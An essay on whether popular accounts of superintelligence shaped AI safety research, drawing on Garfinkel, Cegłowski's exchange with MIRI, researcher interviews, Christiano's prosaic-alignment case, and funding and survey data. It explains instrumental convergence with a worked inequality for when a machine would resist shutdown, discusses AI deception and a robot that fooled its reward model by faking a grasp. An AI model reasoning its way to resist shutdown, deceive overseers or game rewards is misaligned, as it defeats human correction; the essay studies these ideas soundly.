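Some critics believe that the popular accounts did far more than recruit people. In their view, newcomers absorbed a particular story about superintelligence and then went to work on the problems in the story. The case has four premises:

1. Many people who went into AI safety first became interested through these accounts, or through the book and essays that the accounts retell.
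2. The accounts rest on specific assumptions, for example that human-level AI will arrive suddenly and will pursue a goal that somebody wrote down.
3. The newcomers chose research problems that matter mainly if those assumptions are true.
4. They therefore neglected other problems, which they would have worked on if they had met the subject in some other way.

Most critics defend only some of these premises, and they disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the pictures, some blame the arguments Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave for them, and some blame a community that accepted both too readily. If the pictures misled people, they could have avoided the mistake by reading Bostrom instead of Urban. If Bostrom's arguments are unsound, even reading him carefully would not have helped. If researchers tend to believe whatever their most respected colleagues believe, they would have built an agenda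 on any argument those colleagues liked, even one without vivid pictures.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the arguments

Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long criticism from inside the field, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. They worked for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Garfinkel was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed.

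Garfinkel said that *Superintelligence* first got him into the area, and that many people he knew had come in through the book, Yudkowsky's essays, or other things derived from the two. Urban's posts fit that last description. This supports the first premise, although one person's acquaintances are much weaker evidence than the surveys of entrants that others have since run.

Garfinkel mainly criticized an assumption he called the "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for years of narrow tools that barely change the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine with roughly the mental abilities of a person. Garfinkel distinguished this from takeoff, which begins only once such a machine exists. Bostrom and others had argued about takeoff at length, but they often seemed to assume that the machine would arrive suddenly.

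Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that AI systems would take on more tasks each year and that individual systems would gradually become more general. In that case, the first system able to do everything a person can do would already be much better than people at most of it. In an interview for McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he expected that by the time a system could work on its own for a month, it would already have published a number of theoretical physics papers. Such a system would never be on the human step of Urban's staircase, because it would pass people at different tasks in different years.

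The gradual version gives researchers more evidence to work with. Garfinkel expected developers to see fairly important systems fail without destroying the world before they built any whose failure could destroy it. They would then know which safety problems were real, and they might have institutions in place to deal with them. He compared this to climate change, which governments have handled badly, but better than they would have if the climate had changed completely overnight.

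He also doubted that human preferences are too complex to give to a machine. Nobody can state precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, yet developers have trained systems to do both. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine would misunderstand a badly worded instruction, but it is less effective against the worry that a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

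Garfinkel raised another objection, to the argument that a capable machine would probably seize resources and resist being switched off because most possible goals would lead it to do so. He said that counting possible designs is a poor way to predict which one people will build. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but engineers don't choose combinations at random, so nobody expects to board a plane like that.

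But a developer may not be able to see a bad goal as easily as an engineer can see an open window, especially if the system has a reason to hide it. Garfinkel answered that deception would also appear gradually. Children lie well before they are good at it, and adults often catch them. If thousands of AI systems lied and got away with it 90% of the time, people would still catch hundreds. His case against the hidden bad goal therefore depends on his case against the brain in a box, since people can learn from clumsy liars only if those appear before skilled ones.

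Garfinkel had lowered his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from a safety failure by roughly a factor of ten. He compared the classic arguments to a published proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, whose theorem may still be true. Newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, but some consisted of a couple of blog posts, and he was uncomfortable that people were changing careers and donors were giving millions of dollars on that basis.

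He still wanted the field to grow. In a remark he asked the interviewers to add at the end, he estimated that the makers of the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had spent more on it than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He thought the research deserved at least five times the film's budget.

Garfinkel worried about a biologist who might have worked on pandemics and felt pressure to switch to AI. His complaint is about how people chose a field rather than how they chose research problems within it, so it supports the first two premises much better than the last two.

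### Why so few people checked

Garfinkel was surprised by how few detailed, good-faith critiques followed *Superintelligence*. He made exceptions for Hanson, Grace and the essayist Brian Tomasik. Many other critics asked why a clever machine would do something as stupid as turning the world into paperclips, a question Bostrom had answered in the book. Supporters learned to expect bad objections, which made later objections easier to dismiss.

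People inside the community had their own reasons not to voice doubts. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that someone who noticed a gap in the argument might assume an expert had already filled it, perhaps in a private document. Others saw that the arguments were widely accepted and inferred that somebody had vetted them thoroughly. Lempel called this an information cascade, in which each person treats everyone else's agreement as evidence even though few of them have checked the arguments.

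Fuzzy concepts made the arguments harder to check. Garfinkel compared them to Zeno's ancient argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could tell that Zeno's conclusion was false, but by Garfinkel's account nobody explained the error really clearly until around 1900, after mathematicians had developed the necessary concepts. An argument about "intelligence" and "goals" could contain a similar error, but its conclusion is not obviously false, so people would not have the same reason to look for the error.

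In the public discussion that followed the interview, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he was unsure what. He remembered that a few years earlier people had seriously debated whether to recommend doctorates in machine learning, since human-level AI might arrive before the students graduated. By 2020 that concern had faded. He thought a 2018 post by Christiano against fast takeoff had changed many minds, and he saw no reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. He argued that if people changed their views so much without much new evidence, they must have made a mistake either before the change or during it.

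Other participants remembered things differently. Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk for years, objected that LessWrong users had noticed important problems with the classic arguments, and linked to his own posts. Garfinkel agreed that he was not the first to notice them. Another participant doubted that many individuals had changed their minds, and thought that younger people with different opinions had joined. This person recalled that staff at important organisations were already saying in summer 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. The same person remembered only a joke by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there would be time to finish a doctorate. Someone else had heard people worry in earnest that there would not be, and wondered whether this worry was more common in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Europe.

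These recollections come from a few well-connected people, so they can't establish what the average researcher believed in 2017. But the participants who disagreed about the change agreed that people had deferred to supposed authorities. The one who doubted Garfinkel's account described long discussions in 2016 and 2017 of short, cryptic remarks that had reached the group third-hand from some such authority. This person thought most of those present would have learned more from an online course in machine learning.

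A community can also end up in agreement without anyone deferring. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, distrusts very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. Suppose 1,000 people read a gripping argument, 30% find it convincing enough to read another, and the same share continues after each round. After three rounds, 27 people are left. They know the literature better than anyone else and all agree, but they would agree just as firmly if the argument were gripping but wrong.

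As people read further, more of them should reject a bad argument if somebody has written down good objections and readers can find them. Garfinkel's account suggests that this condition was barely met for several years after 2014.

Popular accounts could also influence research through selection, without changing anyone's beliefs. If a story about a self-improving machine that outwits its engineers appeals most to people who already enjoy abstract puzzles about ideal reasoners, the field will fill up with them, and they will work on abstract puzzles. Sempere did not make this claim, and testing it would require information about people who read Urban and lost interest, whom surveys of AI safety researchers don't reach.

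### Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, blamed the pictures, the arguments and the community in a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. He published the text on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk in June 2026.

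Cegłowski answered the stories with one of his own, which he said he was telling to vaccinate his audience against the idea. In it, engineers build a robot that tells jokes and let it help redesign itself. They go home for the weekend, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. Everyone who communicates with it dies laughing, and it builds spaceships to find other species to amuse. The plot is very close to Urban's story of Turry.

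A parody can remind listeners that a story has moved them more than its evidence warrants, but it can't show that the story's premises are false, because people can parody sound arguments too. Cegłowski therefore added eleven objections to the argument itself and eleven to the culture around it. In January 2017, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answered all twenty-two.

Several objections compare machines to people or animals. Cegłowski argued that a brilliant machine without a body might be unable to make people do what it wants, just as Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier. MIRI replied that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to fetch the cat. Cegłowski also noted that a brain surgeon cannot become a better surgeon by operating on the relevant part of his own brain. MIRI answered that a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations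 can install the improvement and restart.

Cegłowski expected any AI to need a long childhood, because it would have to learn from the world at the world's pace. MIRI calculated how much experience a machine could gain from medical records. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 patients in 20 years. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in 3.6 hours, so a machine that learned from a year of its records would gain the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. But records can't replace the slow interaction with the world that Muehlhauser described in his reply to Urban.

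MIRI had the stronger argument in most of these exchanges, because the analogies depended on human limits that software need not share. It was less convincing about existing AI. Cegłowski observed that the successes of 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that after training nobody could find a part to adjust repeatedly to make them more intelligent. MIRI replied that this might or might not be true, but that people could sensibly begin research without believing superintelligence was close. That is a fair answer about when to start, but it leaves open whether theory developed around ideal reasoners would apply to networks trained on data.

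The cultural objections were harsher. Cegłowski called the belief in superintelligence a religion for atheists, with a god, an apocalypse, several kinds of immortality and an urgent need for money. He described AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about and impossible to test with existing technology. Bostrom had listed six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thought some people in Silicon Valley were using this list as a checklist, and he accused technology leaders of imitating the machine they feared.

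MIRI protested that one can make this kind of objection to any strange idea, true or not. Most people who thought they could fly were deluded, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It suggested that the useful arguments are those more likely to persuade people when the conclusion is true. This is right as a defence of the case for AI risk, but it does not address what shaped the research. Researchers might have chosen their problems because a story was thrilling, even if it was also accurate, and finding out would require studying the researchers.

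Cegłowski proposed better science fiction as a remedy, above all the work of the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. MIRI responded with a passage from Lem's *The Investigation* (1959), in which rival powers build ever larger strategic computers, each computer demands its own expansion, and the politicians lose control. Lem had imagined a similar scenario independently of Silicon Valley.

### From the assumptions to the research

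The best support for the third premise, that newcomers built the assumptions into their research, comes from researchers themselves. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The question did not mention popular accounts or theory, but nine people complained that the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, specifically those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Everyone in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so these complaints did not come from hostile outsiders.

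These nine blamed the arguments. Jamie Bernardi said the field had expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas the leading systems owed their power to enormous quantities of training data. If such a system sought power, it might have learned to do so from human writing. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's treatment of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for good results. As Turner described it, Bostrom warned that this would produce a machine bent on maximising its reward, which might then seize control of the reward signal. Turner thought some trained systems might turn out that way, but that the method did not make this inevitable.

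Garfinkel had already pointed out that Bostrom's book covers reinforcement learning only briefly. He recalled about two paragraphs on it in the chapter on giving AI systems goals, although it was one of the main methods for building advanced systems when he spoke. A reader who relied on the book would have learned little about how developers might train a goal into a system. But neither Garfinkel nor Turner named anyone who had avoided studying trained systems for this reason.

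Four of McLean's interviewees made the same complaint about research projects, mostly past ones, as well as arguments. Two of them criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. No one from MIRI was available for an interview, and McLean acknowledged that this left its perspective underrepresented.

Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, defended MIRI. He said that when it did most of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he considered experiments the best kind of work, but he thought they had looked much less promising only three or four years earlier. If he is right, people who had never heard of Urban or Bostrom might have chosen the same projects.

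Hubinger's explanation is only partly satisfying, because other researchers found a different starting point. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI itself mentioned an agenda associated with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who focused on open problems that were easier to tackle in current or near-future systems. So researchers in 2016 had a choice of agenda even without powerful models.

Academic background did not determine which approach researchers chose either. In the discussion with Garfinkel, someone suggested that newcomers preferred machine learning because they had trained in it. Rohin Shah answered that he had studied programming languages, Adam Gleave had worked on distributed systems and Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all three had moved into machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and expected the alternative to do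 more good. Although they all knew the classic case, it did not determine what they worked on.

Even MIRI had moved away from some of the popular assumptions by early 2017. Cegłowski asked how people who can't build a secure webcam could hope to solve ethics and program the answer into a machine on the first try. MIRI replied that this difficulty was a good reason not to attempt it. It wanted systems that pursue limited tasks, accept correction and have little effect on anything else, so that developers could survive some mistakes. The goal that leads to disaster in Urban's story of Turry is open-ended, the kind MIRI hoped to avoid.

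MIRI's views on speed were closer to Urban's, though far more moderate. MIRI listed five beliefs and said that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that self-improvement could create a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". At one doubling a week, a machine would take about four months to become 170,000 times more intelligent, compared with ninety minutes in Urban's account.

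### Who neglected what, and why

Cegłowski thought the obsession with superintelligence did practical harm by distracting people from the pressing questions about machine learning: how people could use it to exploit each other, how carelessness could build immoral behaviour into automated systems, and who would gain power from mass surveillance. He compared this to the physicists of the Manhattan Project worrying so much about whether their test would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

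MIRI expected the opposite effect, since attention to one danger of AI would probably draw attention to related ones. It also argued that the long-term problems looked harder and so needed an earlier start, and that little would be lost if they turned out to be easy. MIRI may well be right about public attention, which can grow, but researchers have limited time, and the hours they spend on the mathematics of ideal agents are not available for auditing software that helps decide who gets parole. Neither side offered figures on whether researchers had moved from one kind of work to the other.

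Eight of McLean's interviewees called the field too insular. Two of them thought it had dismissed researchers who study racism, sexism and concentrated power in AI because it considered extinction infinitely more important. Gleave thought this wasted potential allies, because the technical problems overlap. For example, preventing a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of whether anyone can align it. Three interviewees said the field had for years underestimated public outreach and government policy.

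Urban's pictures could explain the neglect of policy, since no parliament can react to a takeoff that is over within hours, but the interviewees gave other explanations. Bernardi thought policy was neglected because people in Yudkowsky's circle generally mistrusted governments and had little faith in society's ability to coordinate. Holly Elmore suspected that people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Someone with either attitude would have avoided policy whatever they had read about superintelligence.

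Four interviewees blamed deference, and Turner spoke of "hero worship". McLean named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano as the leaders people deferred to. But Christiano expected fairly continuous progress and rejected several premises of the classic arguments, so a newcomer who deferred to him would have learned to doubt that takeoff would happen in seconds.

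## The views that earlier arguments, or machine learning and money, set the agenda

There are two main alternatives to the view that popular accounts set the agenda. One is that Urban and the journalists passed on arguments that specialists had made years earlier, and that those arguments would have led researchers to the same problems without the popular accounts. The other is that researchers worked on whatever they had the tools for, at organisations that could pay them.

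### What existed before January 2015

Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded the institute that became MIRI in 2000. Until 2006, its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2003 Bostrom described a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. Urban's Turry is much the same, except that it makes a different product.

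People were already arguing over the details of goal specification in 2004, eleven years before Urban's series. That year Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which a machine would pursue what wiser people would want, but only where those imagined wishes agree. Urban was unwilling to bet on this proposal. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls it a design philosophy rather than a blueprint and asks how much agreement would be enough.

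In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal-seeking system would try to preserve itself, improve itself, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged. That November and December, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated sudden takeoff on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to rewrite its own code could go from obscurity to dominance very quickly. Hanson already doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, though he had written that same year that the world economy might come to double within weeks.

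By the end of 2014, Bostrom had gathered these ideas into *Superintelligence*, and MIRI had published a technical research agenda. Urban's first post came out about a month later, so he can't have originated the problem, the best-known proposal for solving it, or the main objection to a sudden takeoff.

But the pictures were old too, as Vinge's talk and Yudkowsky's lectures show. In the early "default scenario" that Burden quotes, Yudkowsky expected the first self-modifying AI above human level to have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", because it could improve itself so fast. The specialists who made the arguments already had a sudden takeoff in mind, so dates alone can't separate the arguments from the pictures. A better test is whether the arguments still work without the pictures.

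### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This skill doesn't determine the goal it serves. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program uses to rank moves, the program searches just as well but plays to lose. The thesis implies that developers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to give it a good goal. It doesn't imply that they will build a machine with a terrible one, because it is only a claim about what is possible.

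Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's name for his extension of Omohundro's idea that machines with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Take a machine that people are about to switch off. Let V be the value it places on reaching its goal, p its chance of getting there if it keeps running, and q its lower chance if it doesn't. An attempt to stop the shutdown succeeds with probability s and costs c, including whatever people do to machines they catch trying. The attempt is worthwhile if

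s × (p − q) × V > c

The goal affects this inequality only through the chances of reaching it and its value V, so the same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paperclips and one that cures malaria. Suppose V is 100, p is 0.9, q is 0.1 and c is 10. With a 5% chance of success, the left side is 4, which is below c, and the machine lets people switch it off. With a 50% chance, the left side is 40, which is above c, and it resists. The goal is the same in both cases, but the chance of success could rise over an afternoon or over twenty years. The machine only has to be good enough at avoiding shutdown, which doesn't require it to be vastly more capable than people.

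Nate Soares and colleagues turned this into the design problem of how highly a machine should value an outcome in which people press its off switch. If the value is too low, the machine resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine tries to make people press the switch. Designers could instead balance the values so that the machine is indifferent, but Burden explains that it then has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. A mathematician could work on this problem without a view on takeoff speed.

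The reasoning assumes that the machine acts as if it maximises the expected value of a single score. People don't obviously behave that way, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require it. This weakness is equally serious whether the takeoff is fast or slow.

Burden also finds that the wider case for existential risk doesn't depend on sudden progress. In one of Christiano's scenarios, society gradually hands over policing, manufacturing and company management to many AI systems. Their developers train them on measurable targets such as reported crime, and the systems get better at reducing reports than at reducing crime. People lose control slowly, with no decisive moment, until they have very little left.

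### Six reasons to worry

If researchers had all absorbed one story, one would expect them to give roughly the same reason for their work. At a conference on beneficial AI in 2019, Ngo was struck by how much their reasons varied. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he listed six, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest:

1. A superintelligence will maximise some goal. Nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, and the machine will improve too fast for anyone to correct it.
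2. Even people who knew exactly what goal they wanted would not know how to make a machine adopt it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans want other things.
3. Ordinary machine-learning systems will come to dominate the economy, and competition will stop companies and countries from slowing down to align them properly.
4. No human is safe with absolute power, so a machine that faithfully extends one person's values could still produce a terrible future.
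5. People may misuse obedient AI, for instance to invent weapons or to run a stable dictatorship.
6. AI will probably change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it deserves study even if nobody can say how it will go wrong.

Only the first argument, as Ngo states it, depends on a very fast takeoff. It is also the argument in the story of Turry. The second and third lead to quite different research, on what systems learn in training and on how people can supervise decisions too complex for them to follow.

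However, Ngo considered the first argument the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom when they founded the field, and thought most of the others grew out of it in some way. His list is therefore evidence that researchers had several reasons by 2019, but not that they had them in 2015. He also warned that keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it can be a sign of motivated reasoning. He balanced this with an example he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. Some of those fears would have been wrong, but the overall concern was reasonable.

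The view that earlier arguments set the agenda explains where the ideas came from better than it explains how they reached the people who acted on them. Omohundro published his argument in 2008, but for someone who first read it in 2015, in Urban's story about a machine that writes thank-you notes, Urban was the source that mattered for recruitment. Popular accounts can also change which old arguments people remember. If Urban's readers remembered the first item on Ngo's list but not the second, he could have influenced which problem they chose to work on without inventing anything.

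### Christiano's case for working with existing methods

By 2016 researchers had neural networks that could play Atari games well and had beaten a champion at Go, which Yudkowsky did not have in 2004. That November, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should give most attention to what he called prosaic AI, meaning AI as capable as a person but built with roughly existing methods and no new theory of how intelligence works.

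Christiano put the chance that people would build such a system at more than 10%, and he thought researchers could make nearly as much progress on the problem immediately as they could once the system existed. They could already write a program that might become very capable with enough computing power, but they had no idea how to make it pursue what people want.

Researchers didn't know the design details of future AI systems, but Christiano thought this mattered less than it seemed. If the right approach to alignment depends on an unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has a probability of 40%, researchers who bet on it have a 40% chance of being right. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore make them at most 2.5 times as productive. In general, the gain is at most one divided by the probability of the best guess.

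Christiano also considered what would happen if the work failed. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. Strong evidence of this would be valuable, because it might persuade AI developers to slow down or choose another approach.

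Christiano was still worried about superhuman AI. He imagined an automated company that learns to maximise its profits and becomes better than any human firm at extortion and lobbying as well as at making widgets. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and reward signal. The company could reach that point slowly. He started with machine learning because researchers could get to work on it.

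They soon did. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a way to train a system on a task without writing down its goal. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system then trains to earn a high predicted reward. If the reward model gives clip A a total of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

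e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the choices that people really make.

The team used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips without anyone having to define a backflip. Urban had assumed that programmers write an AI's motivation, but nobody had written this robot's. The method still had a version of the problem he described. In another test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

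Nobody could have run this experiment in 2008, because the learning methods weren't good enough. This strongly supports the view that the available tools determine which problems researchers study. Even MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a new agenda for systems resembling present-day machine learning.

### Employers

The work also came with jobs. Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI to work on alignment and later ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, four of whom worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. Engineers who join such companies get access to models, computers and colleagues who understand both, so it would be odd for them to choose to study an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power.

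Learning from human preferences also proved commercially useful. Companies adopted it to make chatbots helpful and polite, so they had reason to pay for it whatever they thought of superintelligence.

By late 2025 the largest AI companies had many safety teams. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen at Anthropic, working on subjects from interpretability to model welfare, but safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at every company it covers. These are some of the review's estimates of how many people work full-time in various research areas, and some people may be counted in more than one row.

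| Research area | What researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour through training | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out how the parts of a network produce its behaviour | 100 to 200 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's activity into features that people can interpret | 50 to 100 |
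| Control | Get useful work out of models that may be trying to cause harm | 5 to 50 |
| Tiling agents | Study how an AI that modifies itself can stay aligned | 1 to 10 |

These numbers are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but haste can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 500 and 10. According to Arb Research, "most of the industry" funds iterative alignment, while research on tiling agents grew out of MIRI's early theoretical work and has little obvious commercial use.

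A September 2025 tally of specialist organisations shows the same imbalance. It found about 620 full-time technical researchers, of whom eight worked at groups devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should decide, trust itself and accept correction. The total seems low beside Arb Research's figure of 500 people on iterative alignment alone, but Arb Research included company staff who adjust models for release, and it is debatable whether all of them are safety researchers. The September tally also missed many academics.

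A language model sorted the papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 and classed 2,328 as AI safety. Of these, 657 were about interpretability and 27 about agent foundations. Agent-foundations theorists often publish elsewhere, so their share of all safety research is probably above 1%, but it would have to be many times larger to make up a major part of the field. Most of the recent papers also came from outside the specialist community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

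### Funders

Early donors included the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. On 15 January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. That July, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Some of the money went to MIRI and Bostrom's colleagues, but much of it went to university researchers. The funding gave professors who had never thought much about superintelligence a reason to apply for grants.

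Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, made AI safety a focus in 2016. The following year, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies policy. Among the recent conference papers on safety, 120 thank Open Philanthropy, and no other charitable funder gets more than about ten mentions.

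The eight-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI was run and got a board seat as part of the arrangement. Funders also didn't always favour conventional methods. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, Christiano expected to fund mainly subjects outside the usual approaches in machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds. He admitted "a bias towards topics that I consider important", which most grantmakers share.

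### The people who paid had read the books

Money and jobs explain researchers' choice of projects much better than they explain why anyone funded alignment research in 2015. Musk recommended Bostrom's book five months before his donation. Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015 and co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. Burden credits the attention from both the book and progress in deep learning with drawing talent and funding into the field. An OpenAI researcher in 2017 might therefore have owed the job to someone who had read about superintelligence, even without having read about it personally.

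This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the popular accounts had no effect, but it doesn't restore the critics' case. Musk's donation came a week before Urban's first post, so Urban's posts can't have prompted it. A donor frightened by a story about sudden takeoff may still fund work that makes sense only if takeoff is slow, because that is the work applicants know how to do. The accounts could have increased funding without determining which problems it went to.

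*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) shows how hard it is to settle whether earlier arguments set the agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and treat the paper as a technical version of their concerns. They connect its problem of harmful side effects to the paperclip machine, and its problem of supervising AI on difficult tasks to the supervision of a superintelligence. These comparisons are reasonable, but an engineer who had never heard of the paperclip machine could also have noticed the problem of side effects when a cleaning robot knocked over a vase.

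Roytburg and Miller's own data suggest that methods alone don't determine which problems researchers study. They analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Researchers in both groups often attend the same conferences and study the same kinds of model, but 83% of the collaborations between authors stayed within one group. If methods alone determined research problems, one would expect much more collaboration between the groups. The two groups learned different concerns from different people. But they also have different funders, which could account for part of the split.

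### Where the views part

All three views fit the history so far, partly because each allows the others some role. They make different predictions on four points.

If the early popular accounts set the agenda, a large share of researchers must have entered the field through Urban's posts, Bostrom's book or the essays behind them. If the older arguments set the agenda, the book and essays should matter much more than the posts. If machine learning methods and money did, researchers should mention courses, supervisors, job offers and the arrival of impressive models.

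The critics' argument also requires that the accounts changed what readers believed about the speed of takeoff, the gap in intelligence or the way machines get their goals. A reader who already expected a sudden takeoff, and enjoyed reading about one, was not persuaded by the account. If methods and money determined which problems researchers worked on, it would matter little whether anyone's beliefs changed.

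The research agendas may or may not depend on the assumptions in the popular accounts. Some projects are worthwhile only if takeoff is sudden or if people write an AI's goals by hand, and a field full of such projects would support the critics. But the off-switch problem is worth solving at any takeoff speed, and learning from human preferences requires only a system that can learn.

Hanson, Christiano and others argued against a sudden takeoff, and trained networks made hand-written goals look less relevant. If researchers had chosen their problems because they expected a sudden takeoff and hand-written goals, they should have changed course as those assumptions lost support. If they had relied on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, they had much less reason to change. If they had chosen problems for the available tools and salaries, they would have changed course when better models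 and new jobs appeared, whatever they thought about takeoff. Deep learning weakened the old assumptions and supplied the new tools in the same few years, so the order of these changes and the reasons researchers gave at the time are important for telling these explanations apart.

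## How newcomers came to AI safety

If popular accounts drew many people into AI safety, many of those people should mention them when asked how they got in. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave large donations to OpenAI and MIRI, ran the most thorough survey on this question. It covered people who worked on the long-term future or hoped to, and AI safety was one of their main fields.

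### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

Open Philanthropy ran the survey by invitation only. It asked advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields to recommend people whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017. As a rough test, advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person magically barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded. The survey probably took most of them about three hours, and they were paid $200 each.

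Almost 90% of those invited responded, so refusals can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. Advisers recommended people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations the survey covered. Someone who read about superintelligence on a blog and then worked alone would probably not have been invited, however good the work was.

The results also leave out people who lost interest. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, describes it in *Introduction & Takeaways* as primarily data about success stories. If Urban's posts made a thousand students curious about AI safety and 990 of them drifted away, Rose could have heard only from the other ten. This omission is tolerable in a study of who joined the field, but it means the survey can't show how often an account persuades its readers to join.

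Not all the respondents worked on AI. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do, and only three of the groups were for AI: technical research, policy and other AI work. Many respondents were so young that Rose could not tell what they would end up doing. Of all the respondents, 61% had studied at one of fifteen top-ranked universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

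### First contact

The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, at age 20. Rose thinks most of the influences respondents described took effect between 2015 and 2018. The survey was therefore well timed to include people who read Urban's posts when they were new.

However, Open Philanthropy asked about a broad family of ideas, including effective altruism, the rationality writing associated with LessWrong, and Bostrom's arguments about existential risk. So a student who first heard of effective altruism in an ethics seminar and discovered AI safety two years later through Urban would count under the seminar.

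Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 first contacts, or 36%. These people were mostly friends, partners and relatives, and respondents named no individual more than twice. When a friend only mentioned something to read and the reading itself drew the respondent in, Rose usually recorded the reading as the source. So if a worried reader sent Urban's series to a friend, as early enthusiasts hoped, and it captivated the friend, Rose would normally count that friend under Wait But Why.

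Half as many respondents credited Wait But Why with introducing them as credited Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Rose thought this was surprisingly good for a blog. But respondents were referring to two of Urban's posts, one on superintelligence and another, on choosing a career, that linked to 80,000 Hours' careers advice. The blog's total is therefore an upper limit on the number of respondents the AI series introduced.

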